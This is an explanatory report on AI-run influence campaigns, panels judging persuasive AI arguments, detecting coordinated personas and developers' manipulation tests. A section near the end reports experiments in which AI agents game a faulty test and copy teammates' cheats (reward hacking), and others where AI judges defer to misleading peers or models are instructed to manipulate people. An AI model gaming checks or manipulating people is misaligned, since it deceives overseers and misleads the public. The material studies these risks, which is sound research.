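Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes an October Bloomberg report that the operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of such posts. The only available figures are second-hand. The Stochastic Parrot's *Russia's Bots Manufactured the Number* (2026), a machine-written comparison of press coverage, cites a report that views jumped to 200,000 within the first hour and then levelled off. It also cites an estimate by the magazine *Mother Jones* that one such post had probably reached only a few thousand users. If both are roughly right, real people accounted for only a few per cent of the views.

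A false count can still influence those few thousand people. In the Music Lab experiment with inverted download counts, false popularity became real for most songs. But the participants had come to choose songs and saw the counts while choosing. A view count can't influence many people if hardly anyone sees the post.

Another Russian campaign, Storm-1516, did much better. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) interview Linvill and his colleague Patrick Warren about their study of the campaign, which spread invented stories about the extravagance of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy. One claimed that his wife had bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. The campaign placed each story online and used influencers to carry it into communities inclined to believe it. Real people then repeated it without knowing where it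 came from.

Linvill and Warren measured what share of the X posts mentioning Zelenskyy also contained a word specific to a particular story, such as "Cartier" or "yacht". Before each story appeared, the share was close to zero. In the week afterwards, it averaged about 8% across 11 stories.

The stories are by far the most likely cause of the jump, because people had almost never used these words together with Zelenskyy's name before. The 8% is harder to interpret. It includes posts by people who believed a story, people who debunked it, and presumably the campaign's own accounts. Because it is a share of posts, a few very active users could account for much of it. The method relied on influencers with existing audiences, which the data-centre accounts lacked, so the result is weak evidence about networks of newly created AI personas.

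Linvill thinks the aim was to change what people talk about, and that this can matter even if nobody changes their mind, because policymakers may mistake the conversation for public opinion. If so, the sixth premise could hold without the fifth. A legislator who sees hundreds of angry posts might drop a proposal that voters still support.

A campaign may also not need a human audience. Schroeder and colleagues point to "Pravda", a pro-Kremlin network that duplicates articles across hundreds of websites with few human visitors, apparently so that AI developers' web crawlers will collect them. They fear that future models will learn invented claims in training. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a quicker route. On 20 October 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the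 US Senate, of misconduct. By 2 November, AI tools from Google and Microsoft had repeated its claims. The tools more likely found the claims by searching the web than in training, because so little time had passed.

### The dispute over changed minds

Sceptics accept that AI makes propaganda cheaper and better. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) opens with examples including Iranian state propagandists who used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. But the article stresses that whether such campaigns influence public opinion remains in question.

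The most relevant precedent is the campaign that human staff at Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter in 2016. Schroeder and colleagues themselves cite research showing that 1% of users saw 70% of its content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) reports that American intelligence agencies, in a classified assessment, found no sign that any foreign adversary had successfully interfered, although Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns. This is weaker evidence than the Twitter research, because it comes from anonymous sources and the public can't see how the agencies defined success.

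The figures for these campaigns measure different outcomes:

| Campaign | Main figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency, 2016 | No detectable effect on opinions or turnout | Changed opinion |
| Zurich experiment, 2024–25 | Deltas for 9% to 18% of analysed comments | Changed opinion, after one hidden persuader's comment |
| Storm-1516, 2023–25 | About 8% of posts about Zelenskyy | Engagement |
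| Data-centre accounts, 2026 | No engagement for at least 59 accounts | Engagement |
| Midterm videos, 2026 | Perhaps a few thousand real viewers for one post | Reach |

None of them measures perceived consensus, although that is what a network of fake voices would change most directly.

The sceptics' best argument is that if earlier campaigns failed because few people saw them, a machine that writes a thousand times as many posts may only produce more unread posts. The hidden persuasion campaign run by Velez and colleagues also struggled to get attention.

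Asch's conformity experiments give another reason for doubt, because his majorities lost most of their influence when one other person gave the right answer. An operator who fills an open forum with agreement can't easily stop real people from disagreeing there, so a fake majority will seldom be unanimous. Some of Lee and Lee's participants held their view more firmly once they suspected that the agents were coordinating against them.

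Schroeder and colleagues answer that human staff limited the 2016 campaign because they were expensive and slow to revise what didn't work. Personas that take part in a community for months might gain the audience that crude bots never had. This is mostly a forecast so far, though the Zurich accounts offer some support. They earned more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation, in about four months. But they posted on r/ChangeMyView, where people ask strangers to argue with them, and few other places are so welcoming.

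Studies of opinion may also measure the wrong effect. Suppose people guess, on average, that 30% of the country supports some policy. A network of personas reaches a small number of users, who talk about the apparent surge of support, and journalists then report it. Soon the average guess is 40%, both among people who saw the fake posts and among those who didn't. A study that compares the two groups would find no difference. It could also find no change in people's own opinions of the policy, because only their guesses about public support had changed.

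The higher guess could still affect behaviour. In Granovetter's threshold model, a false impression of numbers can lead some people to join in without changing what they want. It can also keep opponents quiet if they think they have already lost.

This reply shows that the earlier studies do not rule out an effect, but it is not evidence that one exists. Researchers could test its prediction by asking people, before and after a campaign, what share of the public holds the view the campaign promotes. If their estimates rise while actual opinion does not change, the fourth premise would have its first direct support. If neither changes, the sceptics would have a much stronger case than they have now.

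In *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, published about two weeks after the midterms, Bode and Groome (2026) write that fundamental questions remain about the technology's reliability and effectiveness. They cite a survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the election. No public assessment from the first month after the vote seems to have measured how the fake videos affected voters' opinions or their beliefs about one another.

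### When real agreement looks fake

People who know that networks of AI personas exist may become too suspicious. Schroeder and colleagues warn that users could mistake real people for bots, and that false accusations could become a way to discredit opponents. They add that some operators may welcome the exposure of their networks, because it also spreads confusion.

An episode in October 2026 suggests that people readily blame bots. After Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company, a story spread that the strikes had silenced Russia's propaganda accounts. People reported calmer replies and fewer trolls, and Zelenskyy remarked that it felt easier to breathe on social media. A chart showed automated traffic from Yandex falling almost to zero, but Facciani (2026), in *The Russian Bots Didn’t Disappear. So Why Did the Internet Feel Nicer?*, explains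 that the chart mostly counted web crawlers, the programs that index pages for search engines. DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, also finds that the evidence doesn't show the bots fell silent, and notes that researchers' shrinking access to data makes such claims harder to check.

Figures from Yan's experiment give an idea of the risk that people will dismiss a real opponent as a bot, though we can't tell from the episode how often this happens. Yan's participants spotted 31% of their AI teammates and mistook 28% of their human teammates for AI. If readers of a forum with 950 people and 50 AI personas did the same, they would suspect about 16 of the personas and 266 of the people, so about 94% of their suspicions would fall on real users.

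The headline of TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026) notes that many Americans already shared the fears about data centres that the accounts were spreading. Someone who read only X's announcement could easily have concluded that opposition to data centres was Chinese propaganda, but the 200 accounts were no evidence either way about what Americans thought.

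## Whether judging in a group protects against a persuasive AI

An organisation that has to decide whether an AI's claims are true can appoint a panel instead of a single reviewer, in the hope that some members will notice what others miss. A panel helps less when its members tend to make the same mistakes.

### What a majority vote adds

In 1785, the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet showed how a group can judge better than its members. His jury theorem covers majority votes on questions with two possible answers. If each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and one member's mistakes don't depend on another's, the majority is right more often than any one member. Its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

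Suppose five judges are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are, so

chance of a right majority = (10 × 0.7³ × 0.3²) + (5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 84%

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four judges are right. The panel is wrong 16% of the time, about half as often as one judge.

Now suppose that all five judges read the same AI-written argument, and that it fools either all of them or none. If it fools them 30% of the time, each judge is still right 70% of the time, but the majority is no more accurate than a single judge. In a milder case, the argument fools everyone 15% of the time, and the remaining mistakes are independent. The majority is then right about 81% of the time, which is nearly as good as before. But even a larger panel can't do better than 85%, because the argument fools every judge the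 other 15% of the time.

An AI could also make each judge less accurate while their mistakes stay independent, for example by persuading some judges and not others. The table shows what happens to the majority.

| Each judge's accuracy | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |

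If an AI cuts each judge's accuracy from 70% to 40%, a lone reviewer's accuracy falls by 30 percentage points, while that of a panel of five deciding by majority vote falls by 52. A majority vote amplifies its members' tendency to be right or wrong, so a panel protects well against an argument that fools a minority of people but does worse than a lone reviewer against one that fools most of them.

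### When discussion helps

Many panels discuss a question before they decide, and researchers disagree about whether discussion makes groups more accurate. Most of the evidence comes from numerical estimates, such as guesses of an ox's weight. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* explains that individual errors cancel out in an average when they are independent and spread evenly around the right answer.

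Lorenz and colleagues (2011) found that this advantage is fragile. When people saw one another's estimates, their answers moved closer together, but the group became no more accurate. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* also warns that answers bunched around a wrong value can look like agreement on the truth.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that seeing other people's estimates made a group more accurate when everybody in the network had about the same influence. When one person at the centre influenced everyone else, the group moved towards that person's view, whether it was right or wrong. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people to explain why such findings conflict. They concluded that the outcome depends on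 how people's first estimates are distributed as well as on the shape of the network. A persuasive AI that talks to every member would occupy the central position, and it could also change their first estimates if it talks to them before they make one.

People in some of these experiments could see one another's numbers but not discuss them. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that allowed discussion. At a live event, 5,180 people each answered eight questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and wrote down their answers. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

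The average of four group answers, from 20 people in total, had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. Answering a second time was not enough to explain the gain, since averages improved by less than 3% on questions the groups had not discussed. In a laboratory version with 100 people, participants said that sharing arguments had contributed most to their group's decision.

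This is good evidence that discussion can help, but it is less encouraging for a single panel. One group's answer was no better than the average of five independent first answers, and the advantage appeared only when Navajas and colleagues averaged at least three groups. Discussion had made answers more similar within each group but more different between groups. The researchers connect this to group polarization, the tendency of a group to end up with a more extreme view than its members' initial average. In the auditorium, averaging across groups partly cancelled their errors because they erred in different directions. A review panel is usually only one group, so there are no other groups' answers to offset its errors.

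An organisation with fifteen reviewers could copy the method used in the auditorium by dividing them into three groups that don't communicate with each other, but this might not work against a persuasive AI. Nobody was trying to mislead the people in the auditorium, and they could correct one another because they knew different things. If an AI had already given every group the same misleading argument, discussion could push them all in the same direction, and averaging the groups' answers would not help.

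### Hearing the other side

In the most relevant experiment, people judged arguments made by an AI. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked 507 people to decide which of two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject was true. The subjects included supersonic passenger aircraft and "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a correct general belief about the subject and half with a mistaken one.

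Some participants questioned a single AI, Claude Opus 4.5, which argued for one of the two statements. Their accuracy was 51% before the conversation and 49% afterwards. Others read a debate in which two copies of the same model argued for opposite statements, and their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Part of this difference may be luck, because the debate readers started lower and had more room to improve.

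Overall accuracy didn't change with a single AI, but that doesn't show whether people resisted it, because the researchers had the AI defend the true statement in some conversations and the false one in others. If these were equally common, judges who believed everything it said would have been right half the time, as would judges who ignored it and guessed.

Carro and colleagues also tested panels of two to four people, who read a debate, gave their own answers, and then discussed the question with a neutral coordinator for up to ten minutes. They were right 63% of the time before the discussion and 62% after it. In another version, one person discussed the question with two LLMs that took opposite sides, and accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, a difference that could be due to chance.

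The largest gains came from voting without discussion, which the researchers calculated from answers they had already collected. The share of groups with a correct majority rose from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 46% to 65%. Carro and colleagues present voting as the best arrangement for human panels, but these figures mostly show the effect of the debate, because they compare a panel before and after reading it, not a panel with a single reviewer.

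Individuals who had read the debates were right 61.3% of the time, so voting added about 1 point and voting weighted by confidence added about 4. The jury theorem predicts a gain of about 5 points for three judges who are each right 61.3% of the time and make independent mistakes. Judging from the percentages, there were only 72 groups, too few to tell whether the true gain was 5 points or none.

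All of these panels read two-sided debates. Carro and colleagues tested the lone AI only on single judges, so the experiment doesn't show whether a panel would resist an AI that nobody argued against. It gives some evidence that an opposing advocate helps people, but very little evidence that a panel does.

In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared four such polls with conversations in which 4,088 Americans discussed the same 65 proposals alone with one of six LLMs. The researchers had not told the models to persuade anyone.

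Average opinions tended to shift in the same direction in the conversations as in the polls. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average opinions shrank by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale in the polls, but did not change detectably after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, whereas people in a poll meet others who disagree with them.

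If that explanation is right, a group gives its members something that a one-to-one conversation lacks. But the comparison can't confirm the explanation, because the polls involved different people and took place up to several years earlier. Poll participants also had access to experts and briefing materials, so the benefit may not have come from the group.

### Support for the person who disagrees

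A panel needs members who will voice disagreement, which is especially hard when the majority has power over them. In Asch's conformity experiments, people found it easier to disagree with the majority when they had a single ally, and an AI might be able to be that ally.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied 96 people in South Korea, in 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The junior believed that the seniors would decide whether to award a bonus. Each group used text chat to choose a team leader and a contractor. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe choice and the junior towards a bold one.

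Every group made one decision without AI and one with an AI that regularly questioned the majority's view. In half the groups, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know this, so they couldn't tell whether the junior had disagreed.

Juniors rated their satisfaction with the decision about 1.2 points higher on a 7-point scale when the AI produced its own objections. One said the AI's dissent had made them feel less alone. The private channel, which Lee and colleagues had designed to offer more protection, lowered satisfaction by about 0.6 points compared with having no AI, and lowered juniors' sense that they could safely speak up by about 1.4 points.

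The interviews suggest that this was because people discounted ideas voiced by the AI. Juniors saw the others pass over ideas that were originally theirs once the AI had voiced them, and one senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The bargaining experiments found a similar penalty for players labelled as AI. Hiding a dissenter's identity behind an AI may protect them from punishment but also make their objection much less persuasive.

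Neither version of the AI gave juniors much influence over the result, and the final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. Only about 12 juniors used each version, and the choices had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of support improves a panel's judgement. It also didn't include an AI that tried to persuade the juniors.

### Panels of AI judges

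Developers can also have AI systems review an AI's work, which is cheaper than paying people. But a panel of AI judges has the weakness that Hossain and colleagues measured, because even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Several experiments from 2026 examine the further problem of AI judges seeing one another's answers.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open models questions with one correct answer, along with the answers of seven supposed peers, who all gave the same wrong answer. They measured how often a model switched from its own answer to the peers' answer. They varied whether the peers belonged to the model's own group, such as "Group Blue" or its model family, or to another group. The table compares the averages with results from a 1990 experiment on people, which the paper cites.

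| Who gave the wrong answer | Models that adopted it | People who adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Peers with no group label | 13.3% | 32% |
| The participant's own group | 16.7% | 58% |
| Another group | 7.6% | 8% |

The pattern is similar, but belonging to the same group had a much smaller effect for models (3.4 points) than for people (26 points). The people and the models answered different questions, so the direction of the effects is more comparable than their size.

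The models also reacted differently from people to an ally, meaning a peer who gave the right answer. An ally from the majority's own group made no detectable difference to how often models followed the majority. When the majority came from the model's own group and the ally from the other group, models adopted the wrong answer more often, 21.4% of the time. Adding one dissenter to an AI panel may therefore not protect it the way it protects people.

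Asking the models to reason before they answered cut the rate at which they followed an unlabelled majority from 13.3% to 6.7%, and removed most of the effects of group labels. Soffer and colleagues recommend that AI judges record their answers before they see anyone else's.

Their peers gave only answers, while those in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) also gave reasons. One model made the final decision after reading the opinions of five others, some of which had been instructed to argue for a wrong answer. Most models coped with one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy fell sharply when there were three. Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time when all five argued for the wrong answer.

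Ko and colleagues found that a single misleading peer did more damage when its argument was longer. This resembles the finding that AI persuades people better when it can make more claims. Most of the models they tested are now well behind the leading ones, although a reasoning model showed a similar weakness.

Carro and colleagues had AI models judge the same debates as people. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were right 51% of the time before they discussed a debate and 48% afterwards, a drop that could be due to chance. Panels of seven that mixed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google improved from 58% to 64%. Outnumbered judges in the uniform panels gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one, while the reverse was true in the mixed panels.

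This is the clearest evidence that variety helps a panel, but the mixed judges also had different invented backgrounds, so using different models may not account for all of the benefit. Panels of seven were not detectably more accurate than panels of three. Requiring three copies of the same model to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%.

A lone AI persuader misled a single AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which was right 84% of the time before questioning the persuader and 77% afterwards. Carro and colleagues did not test this on a panel of judges, either AI or human.

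Agents can also influence each other without being told to persuade anyone. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks (2026)* describes 4,400 simulations in which 18 to 42 agents exchanged posts about a policy for ten rounds. One agent, or two on opposite sides, had instructions to persuade the others. When two persuaders competed, reading their posts predicted which way an agent's opinion would move. Reading posts in which other agents passed on a persuader's position was usually a weaker predictor, though for one model it was about as strong.

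A lone persuader generally moved average opinion towards its own side. With two opposing persuaders, average opinion ended close to the view the model expressed without any discussion, which fits the idea that an opponent limits a persuader's effect, although opinions also swung back and forth more. Agents seldom said they had changed their minds, so a supervisor who only read the transcript would have missed much of the change.

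### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also influence one another through what they do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one automatic test was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. An agent could also break the instructions and cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test.

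In an experiment by Vaid, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of past work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw these cheats in the record still cheated.

When the cheating agent added a message recommending its method, the others copied it no more often, so this was not persuasion in the usual sense. The example itself may have helped them by showing how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. Vaid also found signs that agents took acceptance as permission, since they copied the same code more often when the record marked it as accepted.

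In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents that the test was faulty kept cheating down to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents were silent. The spread also depended on the task and the model. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

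For AI panels, these experiments suggest that judges should not see one another's work before finishing their own, and that testing one judge alone may not predict how it will behave in a group. The experiments are poor evidence about human crowds because the agents have no reputation to lose and no future dealings with their colleagues, and many of their peers are copies of themselves. Results also change sharply with the choice of model or with an instruction to reason first. In direct comparisons, models and people often differ. A correct ally helps people but did little for Soffer's models, and debates made people more accurate but did not improve most AI judges.

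### Building a panel that is harder to mislead

Four features of a panel should make shared mistakes less likely. A fifth safeguard, an opposing advocate, also works for a single reviewer. The table shows how far researchers have tested each against an AI that argues for a wrong answer.

| Feature | Test against a persuasive AI |
|---|---|
| Private first judgements | None that compared panels with and without them |
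| Varied members | AI judges only, with two AIs on opposite sides |
| Protected dissent | None |
| Separate access to evidence | None |
| An opposing advocate | Single human judges and AI judges, with mixed results for AI |

Reviewers who write down their views after reading the AI's argument but before meeting are protected from one another's influence, but not from the AI's. Each should also record a view before reading the argument, so that the chair can see when several reviewers agree only because the same AI-written document changed their minds.

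Having varied members may help a human panel less than one would hope. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, tailoring arguments to individuals made them barely more persuasive. This suggests that one good argument works on many kinds of people, so an argument that convinces an engineer may also convince a nurse. Members with different expertise could still help, because they can check different things.

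A group is more likely to catch an AI's errors if its members check different evidence. For example, an AI's report might cite 20 documents and misdescribe four of them, and each of five reviewers might have time to check two. If they all check the same two, chosen at random, they have a 37% chance of finding at least one error. If they divide the work and check ten different documents, the chance rises to 96%.

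But the reviewers who find an error will often be in the minority, because the others have checked documents that the AI described correctly. A majority vote could then approve the report. When members have seen different evidence and one of them documents an error, approval should wait until the others have looked at it. This rule also protects dissent better than anonymity did in Lee's experiment, because the objector doesn't need anyone's approval and can point to a document everyone can read.

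## Testing, detecting and regulating influence on groups

Readers of a town forum or viewers of a live stream usually can't agree on rules beforehand, as members of a review panel can, so they depend on developers, platforms and lawmakers to notice when an AI is influencing the group.

Developers mostly test persuasion on one person at a time, which can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose that in private conversations, model A persuades an extra 12 people in 100 to sign a petition and model B persuades an extra 9. In a group chat, A's hard sell makes two members object and others side with them, which reduces A's gain from 12 to 6. B's users mention that they have signed, which raises B's gain from 9 to 14. Some kinds of influence can't appear in a one-to-one test, such as the pressure people feel when several agents agree with one another.

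### Why group tests are expensive

People who talk to one another end up more alike, so researchers learn less from each extra member of a group than they would from a stranger. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ICC

Here n is the number of people in each group, and ICC is the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar outcomes are within a group. It is 0 if members' outcomes are no more alike than those of people from different groups, and 1 if all members of a group have the same outcome. With 1,000 people in groups of 20 and an ICC of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + (19 × 0.2) = 4.8. The study then provides as much information as one with about 208 independent people (1,000 ÷ 4.8). Hossain and colleagues used the same correction to calculate how many independent judges a panel of similar LLMs was equivalent to.

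To get more precise results, researchers need more groups, because larger groups hardly help. At an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.2, even a huge group provides no more information than five independent people, so 50 groups provide no more than 250 independent people would. Social influence itself raises the ICC, so strong group effects make a study less precise.

### Separating direct from social effects

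Suppose researchers ask people, in groups of 20, to sign a petition. They assign whole groups at random, because members who hear from the AI could influence those who don't. In half the groups the AI argues for the petition, and in the other half it chats about something neutral. Within each half, members of some groups can see who has signed and discuss it, while members of the others can do neither. The table shows invented results.

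| | Members can't see one another | Members can see one another |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral AI | 10% sign | 14% sign |
| Persuasive AI | 22% sign | 35% sign |

The AI's direct effect is 22 − 10 = 12 points. When members can see one another, the AI adds 35 − 14 = 21 points, so the social effect of its appeal is the remaining 9. Comparing only the two persuasive versions would give 35 − 22 = 13 points, but 4 of those come from people influencing one another without the AI's help.

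A fifth version could show whether the AI's influence spreads to people it never addressed. The AI would talk to ten randomly chosen members of each group, while all 20 could see one another. If 20% of the members it didn't talk to signed, compared with 14% in the neutral groups, the AI would have indirectly raised signing by 6 percentage points.

If the ICC were 0.2 in the groups that interact, researchers would need about 1,900 people in each of the four main versions, or roughly 7,500 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the 9-point social effect. Detecting the 12-point direct effect alone would take fewer than 300. The members of a group also have to be online at the same time, and anyone who drops out changes the experience of the other 19. Unlike the users of r/ChangeMyView, participants could be told in advance that an AI might try to persuade them, and consent to it.

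### What developers test

Google DeepMind (2025) added a formal threshold for manipulation to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which sets capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Under the current version (Google, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over the course of interactions with it. This must also be reasonably expected to result in severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. Google calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially. The wording suits a chatbot that works on one person better than a network of personas, since many of the people a network influences may read its posts without interacting with it.

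*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes how Google tests AI for manipulation. In nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India, researchers told an AI to manipulate participants' choices about matters such as investments and dietary supplements. They measured how often it succeeded and how often it tried manipulative tactics. The AI was least effective on health, and success in one area did not predict success in another. Results from private conversations may therefore not carry over to crowds.

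OpenAI moved in the opposite direction in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which covers the risks it considers most serious. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to have stopped treating persuasion as a core risk and might now see it as a matter for society and regulators.

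OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion, as a systemic risk. It defines capability tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing a new version.

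OpenAI argues that monitoring models after release works better against influence operations than testing them beforehand. This is partly right, because such tests can't show how many accounts an operator will run or which communities they will join. But a developer can monitor only its own services, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) observes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. An operator can also run an open model privately, and Hackenburg and colleagues showed that even a small one can become a capable persuader.

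Anthropic also covers manipulation in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to meet legal requirements, but not in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. It says the thresholds in that policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports two kinds of test for influence operations. In simulated conversations that followed the steps a bad actor might take, Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 94%. Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run a campaign without human prompting. The latest models refused nearly every task when safeguards were in place, and only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks without them.

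The second test bears on whether one operator could run personas that adapt without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic thought its models would still need substantial human direction, but it has released newer ones since. Refusals also don't stop everyone. In September, Anthropic (2026) reported it had disrupted influence operations that used Claude over the previous eight months.

None of these documents describes a test in which people could see and react to one another. King's participants dealt with the AI directly, Anthropic used simulated conversations, and OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of learning how to assess manipulation.

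### Detecting coordination

A platform can try to detect whether an AI wrote a post or whether many accounts are acting together. Coordination is the better sign of manufactured consensus, because honest people may use AI to write their posts and a dishonest operator may pay people instead of using AI.

Software can still pick up clues that people miss. *AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication* compared real social media posts with text from nine open models and found that even the most advanced models' text could be told apart from human writing. But when few posts are AI-written, a detector that is right most of the time can be wrong about most of the posts it flags.

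Suppose a forum has 500 accounts, of which ten are AI personas, and each account writes 20 posts. A detector flags 60% of AI-written posts and 5% of human ones. It will flag about 120 of the 200 AI posts and 490 of the 9,800 human ones, so about four in five flags will be wrong. If the platform instead looks for accounts with at least six flagged posts, it will almost certainly catch all ten personas and will usually flag no human accounts.

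*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, *PLOS ONE*, November 2026) combined detector results in a similar way. Grimme inserted GPT-written messages into real streams of posts and tried several detectors on them. The best used RoBERTa, an older language model. Grimme then grouped its results by user, time and topic, so that a burst of probable AI posts about a new topic could stand out even if no single post was conclusive. The method recovered clear patterns of small campaigns in the artificial data. In posts from the 2024 US presidential election, it found growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity.

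The election result is harder to interpret, because nobody knows which of those posts belonged to a campaign. Some of the growth could have come from real supporters starting to use ChatGPT. Combining results removes a detector's random errors but not its systematic ones. If 15 real people on the imaginary forum had AI polish all their posts, perhaps because they were writing in a second language, the platform would flag about 25 accounts, and most would belong to people expressing their own opinions.

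Other methods look for similar wording. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes a method that turns each tweet into a list of numbers representing its meaning, links tweets with a similarity score of at least 0.9, and looks for clusters. This identified about 26,000 campaign tweets across two case studies, on the hashtags #StopTheSteal and #Plandemic. An operator could try to evade the method by having an LLM reword every post. Rewording would not affect the detector developed in *Exposing influence campaigns in the age of LLMs* (Ezzeddine, Ayoub and colleagues, 2023), which ignores the text and uses only the order of an account's actions and the reactions it gets.

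*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* studied astroturfing, in which a campaign poses as a grassroots movement. It found remarkably similar patterns of coordination in different countries. Its explanation is that people hired to run fake accounts don't care about the cause, so many put little effort into making the accounts look different. LLMs may remove this weakness by making the accounts easier to vary.

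Real movements also coordinate their posts. If a union sends 300 nurses a suggested post at six o'clock, 300 similar posts may appear by seven. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that real grassroots activity often comes in bursts, and that attackers could train their agents to imitate it. They want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated behaviour, and to have a process for handling false positives.

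How a platform penalizes suspicious accounts matters as much as how it detects them. It could leave the nurses' likes out of its rankings while it asked them to confirm that a different person controlled each account. If the platform had flagged them by mistake, this would do less harm than a ban, although even a day's delay could be serious just before a vote.

### Identity checks, an observatory and less reward for fakes

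Schroeder and colleagues want to make manipulation more expensive and more likely to be discovered, though they don't expect any technical defence to be foolproof. One proposal would let people post anonymously after proving that they are real. For example, a trusted body could check a person's identity and issue a cryptographic token. A platform could then confirm that the token was valid and hadn't been used for another account, without learning the person's name.

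This would make a network of 200,000 accounts much harder to build, but it might not stop the 40 personas on the town forum, since an operator could pay 40 people to lend their tokens. The symbolic subscription fee that Schroeder and colleagues also suggest has the same weakness. At $1 per account per month, the large network would cost $200,000 a month and the small one $40.

Identity checks also exclude people. Schroeder and colleagues note that millions of internet users have no identification, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that people can hijack verified accounts. A rule requiring real names would endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. A verification badge can mislead readers if the check behind it is weak. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because people could buy its blue "verified" tick without a meaningful identity check.

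The proposed AI Influence Observatory would be a network of universities, charities and international bodies that share evidence in a standard form and publish verified reports of incidents. If it had been given the account names, it could have checked X's announcement about the alleged Chinese bot farm. It could also commission surveys of what people believe others think. It would depend on platforms for data and on governments for enforcement.

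Schroeder and colleagues also want platforms to stop paying for content that malicious networks spread, to discount fake engagement in rankings and to publish audited figures on bot traffic. Ending payments would hurt operators who want advertising income but not a government that wants influence. Discounting fake engagement could work against both, because fewer people would see their posts. However, platforms must first detect the fakes, and they may not want to, since fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in advertising.

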